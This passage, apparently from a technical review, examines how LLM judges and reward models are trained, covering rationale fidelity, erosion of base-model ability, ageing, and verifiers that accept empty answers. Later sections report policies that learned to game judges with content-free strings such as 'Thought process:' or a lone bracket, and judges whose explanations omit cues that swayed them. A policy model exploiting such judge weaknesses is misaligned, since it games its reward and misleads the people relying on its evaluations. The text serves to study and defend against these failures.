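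Wang and colleagues trained one judge on verdicts alone and another on verdicts and reasons, and tracked both scores for each during training. The verdict scores stayed nearly identical, but the verdict-only judge's score for reasons fell steadily and ended about 24 per cent below the other judge's. On the HelpSteer3 test, the verdict-only judge's rationale consistency was 0.21 after training, compared with 0.25 for the base model. On a separate test of creative writing, it was 0.17, compared with 0.24 for the base model.

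Wang and colleagues also labelled flaws in the individual reasons. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 per cent. Vague reasons, such as that the code "has a logical error" or that one answer is more detailed, replaced reasons that cited specific evidence. They attribute this to the effort of checking evidence, since easier cues earned similar rewards.

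*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in a judge that had first learned to imitate careful evaluations. Outcome-only training then raised the Qwen3-8B judge's spurious correctness from 11.5 to 21.6 per cent. Its accuracy rose from 84.2 to 85.4 on RewardBench but fell from 73.5 to 71.8 on RM-Bench, which pairs subtle errors with misleading style. Greater reliance on style would explain the loss on RM-Bench.

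These results all come from Qwen3 judges with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The Qwen3-8B judge in *R-Align* shows that the decline is not inevitable even within this family.

### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

The simplest remedy, used in *R-Align*, is to give a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and the reasons pass the check. Suppose the judge writes eight rationales for the earlier question about the minutes between 09:40 and 13:05. All eight choose the correct answer, but only three check the arithmetic. Under outcome-only GRPO, all eight get the same reward, so the group contributes no update. With the joint reward, the three careful rationales have an advantage of +1.29 and the others −0.77. *R-Align* used PPO, which gives different numbers but still rewards only the careful rationales.

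Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a score for the reasons called average precision:

AP = (1/H) Σ P(k) · m(k)

Here m(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. With four human points, a judge whose first and third reasons match scores (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the matches come fourth and fifth instead, it scores (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. The judge therefore scores higher when it puts the matching reasons first.

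With average precision, adding reasons to the end of the list never lowers the score and may raise it. Chen and colleagues designed their reward to prevent this. Their judge lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or not, and turns the material ones into criteria before judging. If the reference contains K points, only the judge's first K claims count, and each can match at most one point. The reward is the total match score divided by K, or zero if the verdict is wrong. Without the limit on claims, the judge listed 8.1 differences per pair on average instead of 3.3. Without one-to-one matching, spurious correctness was 9.4 per cent instead of 5.1.

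The reward must still depend on the verdict, not only on the reasons. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted them. Chen and colleagues added the rewards for reasons and verdict instead of multiplying them, which gives some credit for plausible reasons followed by a wrong verdict. Spurious correctness was then 10.2 per cent, twice the rate with multiplication.

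The joint rewards improved judges on both accuracy and the measures they were trained for. In *R-Align*, the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 fell to 29.2 per cent, and its accuracy rose to 76.3. Wang and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.6 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, against 80.3 for the outcome-only version.

The effect on policies is smaller. Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy against each of six judges and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. The average was 53.9 before training.

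| Judge training | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Verdicts only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training on reasons added about two points over training on verdicts alone. Much of the gain came from WildBench and Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks also scored by LLM judges. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, the policy's score on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems fell from 67.6 to 64.2 with training on reasons, compared with 58.3 with training on verdicts alone. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, however, training on reasons led to the larger drop, from 32.0 to 26.9, compared with 30.3 for verdicts alone.

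One result in the table does not fit the argument. Outcome-only training had worsened the 14-billion-parameter judge's reasons on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained against it did 0.3 points better than the one trained against the original model. That difference may well be noise, but there is no sign here that the worse reasons did any harm.

Lai and colleagues report that the fidelity score predicts policy performance far better than accuracy does. Across benchmarks, fidelity's correlation with the policies' average scores is 0.92 to 0.96, while accuracy's is 0.22 to 0.38. The calculation covers only seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B, and much of the contrast depends on RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is still the better predictor on each benchmark, but accuracy also appears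 informative.

Wang and colleagues found a clearer benefit in creative writing. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each of their two judges and tested it on Arena-Hard v2. On creative writing, it scored 69.1 with the judge trained on reasons and 62.0 with the outcome-only judge, a gap well outside the confidence intervals. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping intervals. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain constraints, such as word limits, that a careless judge fails to check.

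The policy results in *RIGHTDIFF* are weaker evidence about reasons. Chen and colleagues used their judge to label preference pairs for DPO, and the resulting policy beat policies trained on labels from several other reward models. They did not train a policy on labels from the outcome-only version of their judge, so the benefit could come from other parts of the judge's training. DPO on pairs labelled in advance also gives the policy little opportunity to find the judge's mistakes.

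### Who decides what the right reason is

In *R-Align*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, graded other models' reasons against them, and was also one of the judges tested. It had the lowest spurious correctness on all three benchmarks, at 5.6, 1.7 and 1.6 per cent. Part of that lead is probably an artefact, because a model's reasons should be easy to match with references it wrote itself.

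The way the references were made adds to this advantage. HelpSteer3 comes with human explanations, which Gemini combined into one rationale. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, Gemini was given the correct verdict and asked to justify it. Gemini's own accuracy on PPE-Preference was only 62.7 per cent, so it had to justify a verdict it had not reached as a judge on more than a third of those pairs. These pairs don't count towards Gemini's own spurious correctness, which covers only correct verdicts, but other judges that got them right had to match Gemini's justifications.

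Lai and colleagues checked Gemini's grading against human annotators on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs that Qwen3-14B had judged correctly. Gemini's F1 score was 0.904, where 1 is perfect agreement. A grader that passed every rationale would score about 0.75 if 60 per cent deserved to pass, which was Qwen3-14B's rate on the full benchmark. The annotators worked from the same reference rationales as Gemini, so the check supports Gemini's matching of rationales to references but does not test whether the references were right. It included no pairs from the two benchmarks where Gemini derived the reference rationales from the verdicts.

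Other results make it unlikely that the measure only tests resemblance to Gemini. With reasoning, GPT-5 had spurious correctness of 11.7 per cent on HelpSteer3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 12.5 per cent, both far below the small open models. Wang and colleagues, who used human explanations and a different grader, also placed GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro among the stronger models. Replacing their Qwen grader with DeepSeek-R1 barely changed the scores.

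The two measures nevertheless rate the best judges very differently. On HelpSteer3 pairs, Gemini 3 Pro's reasons passed Lai and colleagues' check on more than 94 per cent of its correct verdicts, but no model recovered much more than 40 per cent of the points in Wang and colleagues' lists. The gap is partly because *R-Align* checks only for the decisive factors, while rationale consistency counts every human point. A judge may also have a good reason that the reference leaves out, so neither figure is simply the share of sound reasoning.

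In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) object to any scoring of rationales by how well they match a reference, because a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on unsupported claims. Their method, DeCert, has language models check whether the answers support the rationale's claims, whether the rationale covers the important issues, and whether it establishes enough to justify the verdict.

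The last check assumes the worst case, in which the other answer is better on every criterion the rationale leaves out. For code, DeCert weights correctness at 0.40, instruction following at 0.25, completeness at 0.20 and clarity at 0.15. If a rationale shows only that answer A is clearer, the worst-case result is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, so clarity alone does not justify choosing A. If the rationale shows that A is better on correctness and instruction following, the worst-case result is 0.65 − 0.35 = +0.30, so A wins regardless of the other criteria.

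Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on preferences between rationales scored this way. It scored 76.2 on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5 for a version trained only on verdicts from the same data. The 8-billion-parameter judge from *R-Align*, which they also tested, scored 72.8. That judge was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of matching. It does show that training on reference reasons does not guarantee an advantage over a good outcome-only judge. DeCert also depends on a language model to decide which issues are important.

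### Whether the stated reason moved the verdict

A judge could write the same reasons an expert would give and still base its verdict on something else. *R-Align*, *RIGHTDIFF* and DeCert all grade the written reasons, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that text alone cannot distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification made up afterwards. A policy trained against the judge learns to produce whatever changes the verdict, whether or not the judge mentions it.

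Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six judges by attaching false labels to otherwise unchanged answers. In one test, they dated one answer 1950 and the other 2025, then swapped the dates. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its explanations never mentioned the dates. For Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, the change was 71 points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates either. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the dates in about half of their explanations on factual questions, but their verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points.

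These models were older, and each condition used 100 pairs per dataset. The models were also asked to give their choice before their reason, so the reason probably didn't affect the choice. Generative reward models usually reason first, which might make their explanations more faithful.

Some evidence suggests that the order of verdict and reasoning matters. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that five small judges opened with one verdict and then reasoned their way to the other on at most 5.5 per cent of pairs. By contrast, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that when a judge reasons first, its verdict merely records a commitment already made in the text. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges generally became less consistent when told to skip the explanation, although a few of the strongest remained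 stable or improved on hard pairs. Written reasoning therefore affects many verdicts, but a cue that it never mentions could still have steered it from the start.

Requiring evidence before the verdict may help with such cues. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of summaries with the same content. The researchers falsely labelled which summary in each pair a language model had written. When shown the true labels, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases. Asking them to consider set criteria made little difference. When they had to write notes quoting the evidence and then score the summaries from those notes alone, the rate fell to between 5 and 22 per cent. The judges also declared many more ties with this method, which is appropriate for equivalent summaries but may not be for pairs that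 really differ. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summarisation and report no confidence intervals.

Another approach is to change an answer and see whether the judge's reasons change with it. Sun and colleagues made small edits to one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed. Their Llama 3.1 8B judge updated its assessment of that issue in 64.5 per cent of cases before DeCert training and 88.9 per cent after. The share of rationales that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0 to 11.1 per cent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this greater responsiveness does not establish that the reasons reflect how the judge decides.

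A judge's verdict may leave out much of the relevant information inside the model. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with predictions from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On RewardBench 2, the verdicts were right 62 per cent of the time on average and the best probe 91 per cent. On JudgeBench the figures were 52 and 55 per cent, so probing did not always help much. Probes are fitted to labelled pairs, and some of their advantage may come from patterns specific to a benchmark.

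A direct test would measure how much the verdict depends on the written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) applies this kind of test to reasoning models in general, and finds that outcome-only training can improve accuracy without making the answer depend more on the reasoning. Adding a reward for that dependence, or first training on a small set of expert reasoning, increased it. *R-Align*, *RIGHTDIFF* and the Qwen team's experiments do not include such a measure, so their gains could come from judges that base their verdicts on better reasons or from judges that have only learned to write better reasons.

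## Whether judge training weakens the ability the base model had

Judge training causes erosion when the trained judge does worse than the same base model, merely prompted, on tasks outside the training data:

erosion on a test = accuracy of the prompted base model − accuracy of the trained judge

A positive figure means the developer would have got better verdicts on that test by leaving the model alone.

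An untrained model's measured accuracy as a judge depends heavily on the prompt. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B in *Generative Reward Models*, using pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset about following general instructions. The untrained model picked the preferred answer 52.3 per cent of the time when it had to choose at once, and 67.8 per cent when it reasoned first. A trained judge that scored 60 per cent would therefore look like an improvement over the first result but a decline from the second. The better prompt is the fairer baseline, since a developer who skipped training would use it.

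Several other problems resemble erosion, but different comparisons reveal them:

| Problem | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Erosion | Trained judge and prompted base model, on tasks outside the training data |
| Narrowing to one format | Trained judge in the format it learned and in another format |
| Ageing | Trained judge on answers from older models and from newer ones |
| Hidden loss of robustness | Trained judge and base model on empty or deceptive answers, after accuracy on ordinary answers has risen |

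A narrowed judge may reply with a letter when the prompt asks for a grade, but still be able to tell that 215 minutes is the wrong answer to the earlier question about 09:40 and 13:05. An aged judge may be as good as ever on the answers it was trained on. In both cases the original ability could be intact, and only a test of the base model can show whether it is.

### Four early judges compared with GPT-4

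*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four open judges released in 2023 on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade one answer, and Auto-J to do both. The first two columns of results below are percentages of correct verdicts, and the last is the correlation with reference grades.

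| Judge | JudgeLM test (pairs) | PandaLM test (pairs) | Prometheus test (grades) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus 13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.74 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 at grading but did badly at choosing between two answers. Much of that failure came from the format. Having Prometheus grade each answer separately and then comparing the grades raised its accuracy from 24.6 to 54.2 per cent on the JudgeLM test and from 29.0 to 45.3 per cent on the PandaLM test. Its weights had not changed, so it already had the ability to get those extra verdicts right.

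The judges also did not adapt to changes in their instructions. JudgeLM and PandaLM gave their usual output even when prompted to explain before deciding. On tests of factual accuracy and toxicity, Auto-J and Prometheus did about as well with their original general prompts as with prompts that named the quality to check. Huang, Qu and colleagues conclude that the judges had lost the general ability to follow instructions. They also cite a fall in JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test, from 68.2 to 41.1 per cent, when the prompt included worked examples. This is weaker evidence, because the examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy, from 75.8 to 64.9 per cent.

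They argue that these failures occur because fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. They trained three models on each judge's data: Vicuna 7B writing its verdict as text, Vicuna 7B with a new output layer that could only classify, and DeBERTa, a text classifier about a twentieth of the size. On the JudgeLM test, the models scored 82.4, 82.2 and 81.3 per cent respectively. The models' verdicts also matched one another (F1 scores of 83 to 85) far more closely than they matched GPT-4's (64 to 65). DeBERTa fell well behind only on the Auto-J test, probably because many of the test's examples were too long for it to process in full.

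The experiment shows that a model can pass these tests without a large language model's abilities. It does not establish whether the larger model has lost those abilities, since a judge that had kept all of them could produce the same scores.

The judges' results on LLMBar are a stronger sign of trouble. The benchmark's harder sets pair a correct answer with a wrong one that looks better. The four judges scored between 17 and 47 per cent on those sets, where guessing would give 50, and GPT-4 scored 64 to 77. The four judges evidently preferred polish to correctness, but the Vicuna and early Llama models they were built on may have had the same preference before judge training. Huang, Qu and colleagues compare the judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but don't report the base models' accuracy under a plain judging prompt. Their study is therefore good evidence of narrowing, but it doesn't show whether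 training eroded an ability the base models had.

The proposed remedy works around the narrowing by measuring the judge's confidence relative to its own foundation model and sending the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. This raised JudgeLM's average over four test sets from 69.7 to 77.5, close to the 78.9 that GPT-4 achieved alone. The judge's confidence can therefore help identify cases outside the range of its training.

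### Newer answers and unseen questions

A judge trained on the answers of today's models will soon have to grade answers from newer ones. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, simulated this with two groups of open models. The older group solved 17 to 26 per cent of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the newer group solved 42 to 50 per cent. Every test pair held one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so a judge could not choose correctly by recognising which model wrote each answer. The judges learned from GPT-4o's explanations by imitation, DPO or both, and a verdict counted only if it was right with the two answers shown in either order.

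The untrained models are included in the results, which makes a proper comparison possible. These are the percentages for Mistral 24B on problems that were absent from its training:

| Judge | Older models' answers | Newer models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.8 | 38.0 |
| DPO on older models' answers | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| DPO on newer models' answers | 66.3 | 69.7 |

The judge trained on older answers lost 3.2 points on newer ones. Singh and colleagues found such a drop for all three base models and all three training methods, and conclude that the judges are not future-proof. But in mathematics the three untrained models fell by an average of 3.5 points, almost as much as the 3.6 for the nine trained judges. Newer models' mistakes may simply be harder to spot. The comparison is imperfect because the untrained models had less room to fall, having scored only 28 to 41 per cent when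 independent guesses would earn 25.

Retraining gives clearer evidence that judges become outdated. In all nine cases, judges trained on newer answers were better at judging newer answers than those trained on older ones, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The Mistral judge in the last row did worse on older answers than on newer ones, whereas the untrained model did better on older answers. Training the old judge further on newer answers helped less than training a new judge from scratch. With DPO, further training added 3.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, nothing for Ministral 8B and 0.7 for Mistral 24B, while training from scratch added 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4.

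The judge's score fell more on new questions than on new answers to familiar ones. The Mistral judge trained on older answers scored 76.6 per cent on fresh answers to problems from its training set and 68.6 per cent on unseen problems. The untrained model scored almost the same on both sets, 41.0 and 40.8 per cent, so the difference must come from training. The judge had probably learned the solutions to some of the training problems, which would help it judge new answers to those problems but not answers to other problems.

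Every trained judge stayed above its own base model in every test, so none of this was erosion of the base model's ability. The ageing Mistral judge was still 27 points ahead of its base model on newer answers. Judges trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, also stayed ahead, and their ageing was milder. But Singh and colleagues tested each judge only on the kind of question it had trained on. A judge trained on mathematics could have become worse at grading advice or stories, and these tests would not have detected it.

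### Judges that fell below their base model

Mahan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B judges on UltraFeedback and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. Most of the judges learned by imitating rationales that led to the right verdict, and they differed in where those rationales came from.

| Source of the rationales | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
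|---|---|---|
| No training, reasoning prompt | 67.8 | 75.2 or 77.8 |
| The judge itself, three rounds | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, first round | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, then the judge itself for two more rounds | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| GPT-4 throughout | 62.6 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4, then the judge itself for two more rounds | 71.7 | 78.3 |
| The judge itself, with DPO on right and wrong rationales | 73.9 | 81.9 |

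The paper reports two RewardBench scores for the untrained model, but the main result holds with either. The judge that started from the 70-billion-parameter model's rationales scored slightly higher than its base on UltraFeedback, the training dataset, and about 12 to 14 points lower on RewardBench. Testing only on UltraFeedback would have missed this loss. Imitating GPT-4 throughout made the judge worse on both.

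Training on rationales written to fit a known verdict had a similar effect. The resulting judge matched the DPO judge on held-out pairs but fell below the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the experiment with UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems.

They suggest that the rationales differ too much from what the judge would write itself, so it learns to reproduce them on familiar prompts but writes something else on unfamiliar ones. This fits the GPT-4 results, since two further rounds on the judge's own rationales restored its performance. It doesn't fit the judge that began with the 70-billion-parameter model, whose RewardBench score fell from 77.1 to 68.8 and then 63.4 in the rounds where it used its own rationales. The paper doesn't explain that decline.

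Judges trained on UltraInteract also performed differently depending on whether they reasoned before giving a verdict. A judge trained to give only its verdict reached about 94 per cent on held-out pairs, up from 68.8 for the prompted base model, but it scored 70.8 on RewardBench's reasoning questions, where the base model scored 76.6. A scalar reward model trained on the same data did worse than chance on those questions. The DPO judge, which reasoned first, rose to 87.2 on them and fell from 78.0 to 75.0 on the rest of RewardBench. Part of the verdict-only judge's deficit may come from having to answer at once, since the base model reasoned first.

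*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same base model, Qwen2.5 7B, on different mixes of data and found that the mix determined whether it got worse at predicting human preferences. The tests included PPE Correctness, where one answer is objectively right, and PPE Preference, which uses human votes. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised accuracy on PPE Correctness from 56.7 to 62.8 per cent but lowered it on PPE Preference from 60.4 to 54.7. Guessing would give 50, so the judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance at predicting what people prefer. Adding questions from other subjects brought PPE Preference back to 59.8, and adding human preferences raised it to 64.3. PPE Correctness also rose, to 65.5.

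Judges released by other groups showed a less consistent pattern in the same tests. RM-R1 has two versions, one built on Qwen2.5 7B and the other on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On PPE Preference, the Qwen2.5 version scored 65.2, against 60.4 for its base model. The distilled version scored 53.5, against 59.8 for its base, even though it had gained five points on RewardBench. The judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* scored 58.8 on PPE Preference, one point below its base, but Sun, Yu and colleagues used at most 512 pairs from any subset, so a difference that small is probably noise.

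Judge training can also weaken a model's grading of some qualities and not others. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared Latxa 70B, a Llama-based model for Basque, before and after fine-tuning as a judge, on a benchmark that scores twelve skills. After training, its grades for conciseness, readability and insightfulness agreed slightly better with the reference grades, but agreement generally fell on the other skills, especially factuality and metacognition, which is a model's awareness of what it does and doesn't know. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may have encouraged hallucination, though it doesn't test this. It recommends prompting a large model rather than fine-tuning one on data from another domain.

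These losses are all in the judges' verdicts. In *R-Align* and the Qwen team's experiments, outcome-only training had instead made the judges' reasons worse, while their accuracy held steady or rose.

### A more accurate verifier that is easier to fool

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to build a better verifier for mathematics. Rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14 per cent of right ones, usually because of how the answer was written. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on examples of the model's own correct verifications to produce R1-Distill-Verifier. On the difficult cases that the rules had rejected, precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and recall (the share of right answers that were accepted) rose from 0.49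 to 0.62.

The researchers then trained a Qwen2.5 7B policy, using each verifier to recheck answers that the rules rejected. The policy's best average on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3 with the untrained model as verifier, 55.6 with the more accurate trained verifier, and 55.0 with rules alone. They also found reward hacking in the run with the trained verifier.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured what had changed by testing both verifiers on 1,000 ordinary answers from a policy, half of them right, and on strings that contained no answer.

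| Measure | Base model | R1-Distill-Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Static accuracy | 0.933 | 0.979 |
| Accepts a lone opening bracket, "{" | 13% | 63% |
| Accepts the words "Thought process:" | 37% | 61% |
| Policy runs with exploitation, hard problems | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Fine-tuning appears to have removed more than two-thirds of the verifier's errors on ordinary answers and made it almost five times as likely to accept a bracket as an answer. Both can be true because answers like a bracket are very rare in ordinary samples. Of 174,760 answers that Lyu and colleagues sampled from the untrained policy, only 19 belonged to any of the 14 families of empty or deceptive answers they studied. At that rate, a test of 1,000 answers would usually contain none.

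By a rough calculation, the base model becomes the more accurate of the two verifiers once brackets make up about one in six wrong answers. This assumes that each verifier is as accurate on right ordinary answers as on wrong ones, and that the tester replaces some of the wrong ones with brackets. Policy training can quickly push the share of brackets past that point if a bracket gets a higher reward than an honest attempt.

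On the hard problems in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the policy's answers early in training. The base model would accept a bracket as an answer less often than that on average, while R1-Distill-Verifier would accept one about three times as often.

The comparison has a flaw because the two models received different prompts. R1-Distill-Verifier saw the original question and instructions to compare the answers step by step. The base model saw only the two answers, and its prompt told it to reject nonsensical ones, such as a random string, which the trained verifier's prompt did not. Some of the difference between 13 and 63 per cent may come from the prompts. Running both models with both prompts would separate the effect of the prompt from that of training, but Lyu and colleagues kept each verifier's native prompt because they wanted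 to predict how a policy would exploit it in normal use.

The case still shows that a developer can't infer robustness from a rise in accuracy. It doesn't show that fine-tuning always makes verifiers easier to fool, and some verifiers, such as Master-RM, have been trained specifically to reject empty answers.

### Training that kept or raised ability

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, argue that learning to judge can help a model with other tasks. They first trained their judge, RISE-Judge-32B, to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts and reasoning, then trained it with DPO on the pairs that GPT-4o had failed to judge reliably. About a fifth of the training data was ordinary conversation, included to keep the model from forgetting its other skills. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the judging instructions, sometimes with new criteria, another output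 format or another language.

The judge scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. On seven tests of general ability, it averaged 83.4, compared with 83.1 for the Qwen model. General ability matters most when one model serves as both judge and policy, because it must answer questions as well as grade answers.

RISE-Judge's small overall gain includes losses on some benchmarks. It was ahead by 3.0 and 1.1 points on two Chinese-language exams and slightly ahead on MT-Bench. It was behind by 0.7 points on MMLU (a broad knowledge test), 0.8 on school mathematics and the equivalent of one point on a Chinese chat benchmark. These differences are small enough to support the claim that judge training did little harm, but they are weak evidence that it improved the model in general.

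The comparison is also indirect. Yu and colleagues trained RISE-Judge from the Qwen2.5 32B base model and compared it with the assistant that Qwen's developers had built from the same base. The result shows that a fairly small amount of judge and conversation data can produce a model about as capable as that assistant. For a direct comparison, they also used DPO to train the assistant itself on judging, which raised its RewardBench score from 87.0 to 91.8, but they don't report how this affected its general ability.

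The varied instructions seem to have prevented the narrowing found in the judges of 2023. RISE-Judge's RewardBench score changed little between the benchmark's standard English prompt, a short Chinese prompt and a long Chinese prompt with detailed criteria. But all three prompts asked for the same kind of pairwise verdict, and Yu and colleagues say the judge is still unreliable at grading single answers.

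Sun, Yu and colleagues later tested the 7-billion-parameter version of the judge. It scored nine points higher than Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on RewardBench. On PPE Preference, which measures how well a judge predicts human votes, it scored 59.8 and Qwen scored 60.4, so training had effectively left that ability unchanged.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also compares small judges with their base models and reports that fine-tuning made their verdicts more consistent. Consistency is useful, but a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so the result is weak evidence that the judges kept their other abilities.

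A judge may also fail to use an ability it still has, and this can happen without any training. *S2J* measures how often a model misjudges a pair of answers to a problem that it can solve:

P(wrong verdict | the model solves the problem when asked directly)

Across several popular models, the rate of solving a problem correctly but then preferring a wrong answer ranged from 14.9 to 35.2 per cent. For example, a model might work out that there are 205 minutes between 09:40 and 13:05, then prefer the answer that says 215. When the prompt included the right answer, judging accuracy rose to around 95 per cent for all the models, which suggests that they could compare answers well enough but often failed to solve the problem while judging.

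For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 33.7 per cent on mathematics problems and 44.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The GPQA figure probably overstates the problem, because the questions are multiple choice and a model sometimes picks the right option by guessing. Lucky guesses are much rarer in mathematics, where the model has to produce the answer.

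The proposed training makes the judge solve the problem before choosing the better answer. The judge earns 0.5 for a correct solution and 0.5 for a correct verdict. For tasks with no single right answer, a scalar reward model scores the judge's attempt, and the judge earns the first 0.5 if that score is closer to the better answer's score than to the worse answer's. The judge can earn that 0.5 only on pairs that the scalar model ranks correctly.

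| Reward in training | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Solved but misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 | 60.4 | 37.3 |
| Solution only | 53.4 | 52.5 | 44.5 |
| Verdict only | 62.5 | 62.7 | 30.4 |
| Solution and verdict | 65.5 | 64.3 | 21.1 |

The figures are percentages. The untrained model used a standard judging prompt, so some of the improvement in the last row may come from the instruction to solve the problem first. Adding the two rewards gives half credit for a correct solution followed by a wrong verdict. *RIGHTDIFF* avoided this weakness by multiplying its rewards.

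Even the verdict-only judge, trained only on outcomes with a varied mix of data, was more accurate than its base model in all three columns. Training that rewarded only the solution reduced accuracy, and the resulting judge was close to guessing on human preferences. It also misjudged more of the problems it could solve than it had before training.

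## Empty answers that judges accept

The verifiers that accepted a lone bracket were small models, but much larger judges make similar mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues came across the problem when a training run went wrong. They then tested ten existing judges and published the results in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (July 2025).

The policy in that run, Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 30,000 questions with reference answers. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, received each question, the policy's answer and the reference answer, and replied YES if it judged that the two answers matched. During training the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The run's KL penalty, with a coefficient λ of only 0.01, was too weak to prevent this. Zhao and colleagues then gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94 per cent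 of them with only "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with phrases such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90 per cent of these answers.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) saw similar collapses. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on MATH, a set of secondary-school mathematics problems, with Qwen3 30B as the judge. In five of ten runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. The same happened in three of ten runs on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems. Across all 20 runs, 88 per cent of the wrong answers the judge accepted contained no text. In each of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, which solved more of the problems, the judge accepted fewer than 200 wrong answers.

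### Ten answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues tested judges with ten fixed answers that solve nothing: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They paired each answer with every question in five datasets. GSM8K, MATH and AIME cover mathematics in rising order of difficulty, and Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover a wider range of subjects. They prompted general-purpose judges to reply NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete, so every YES was an error. Specialised judges used their own standard prompts.

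The table gives the false-positive rate, averaged over the ten answers, for seven of the judges. The last column gives the highest rate for any one answer on any dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
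| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |

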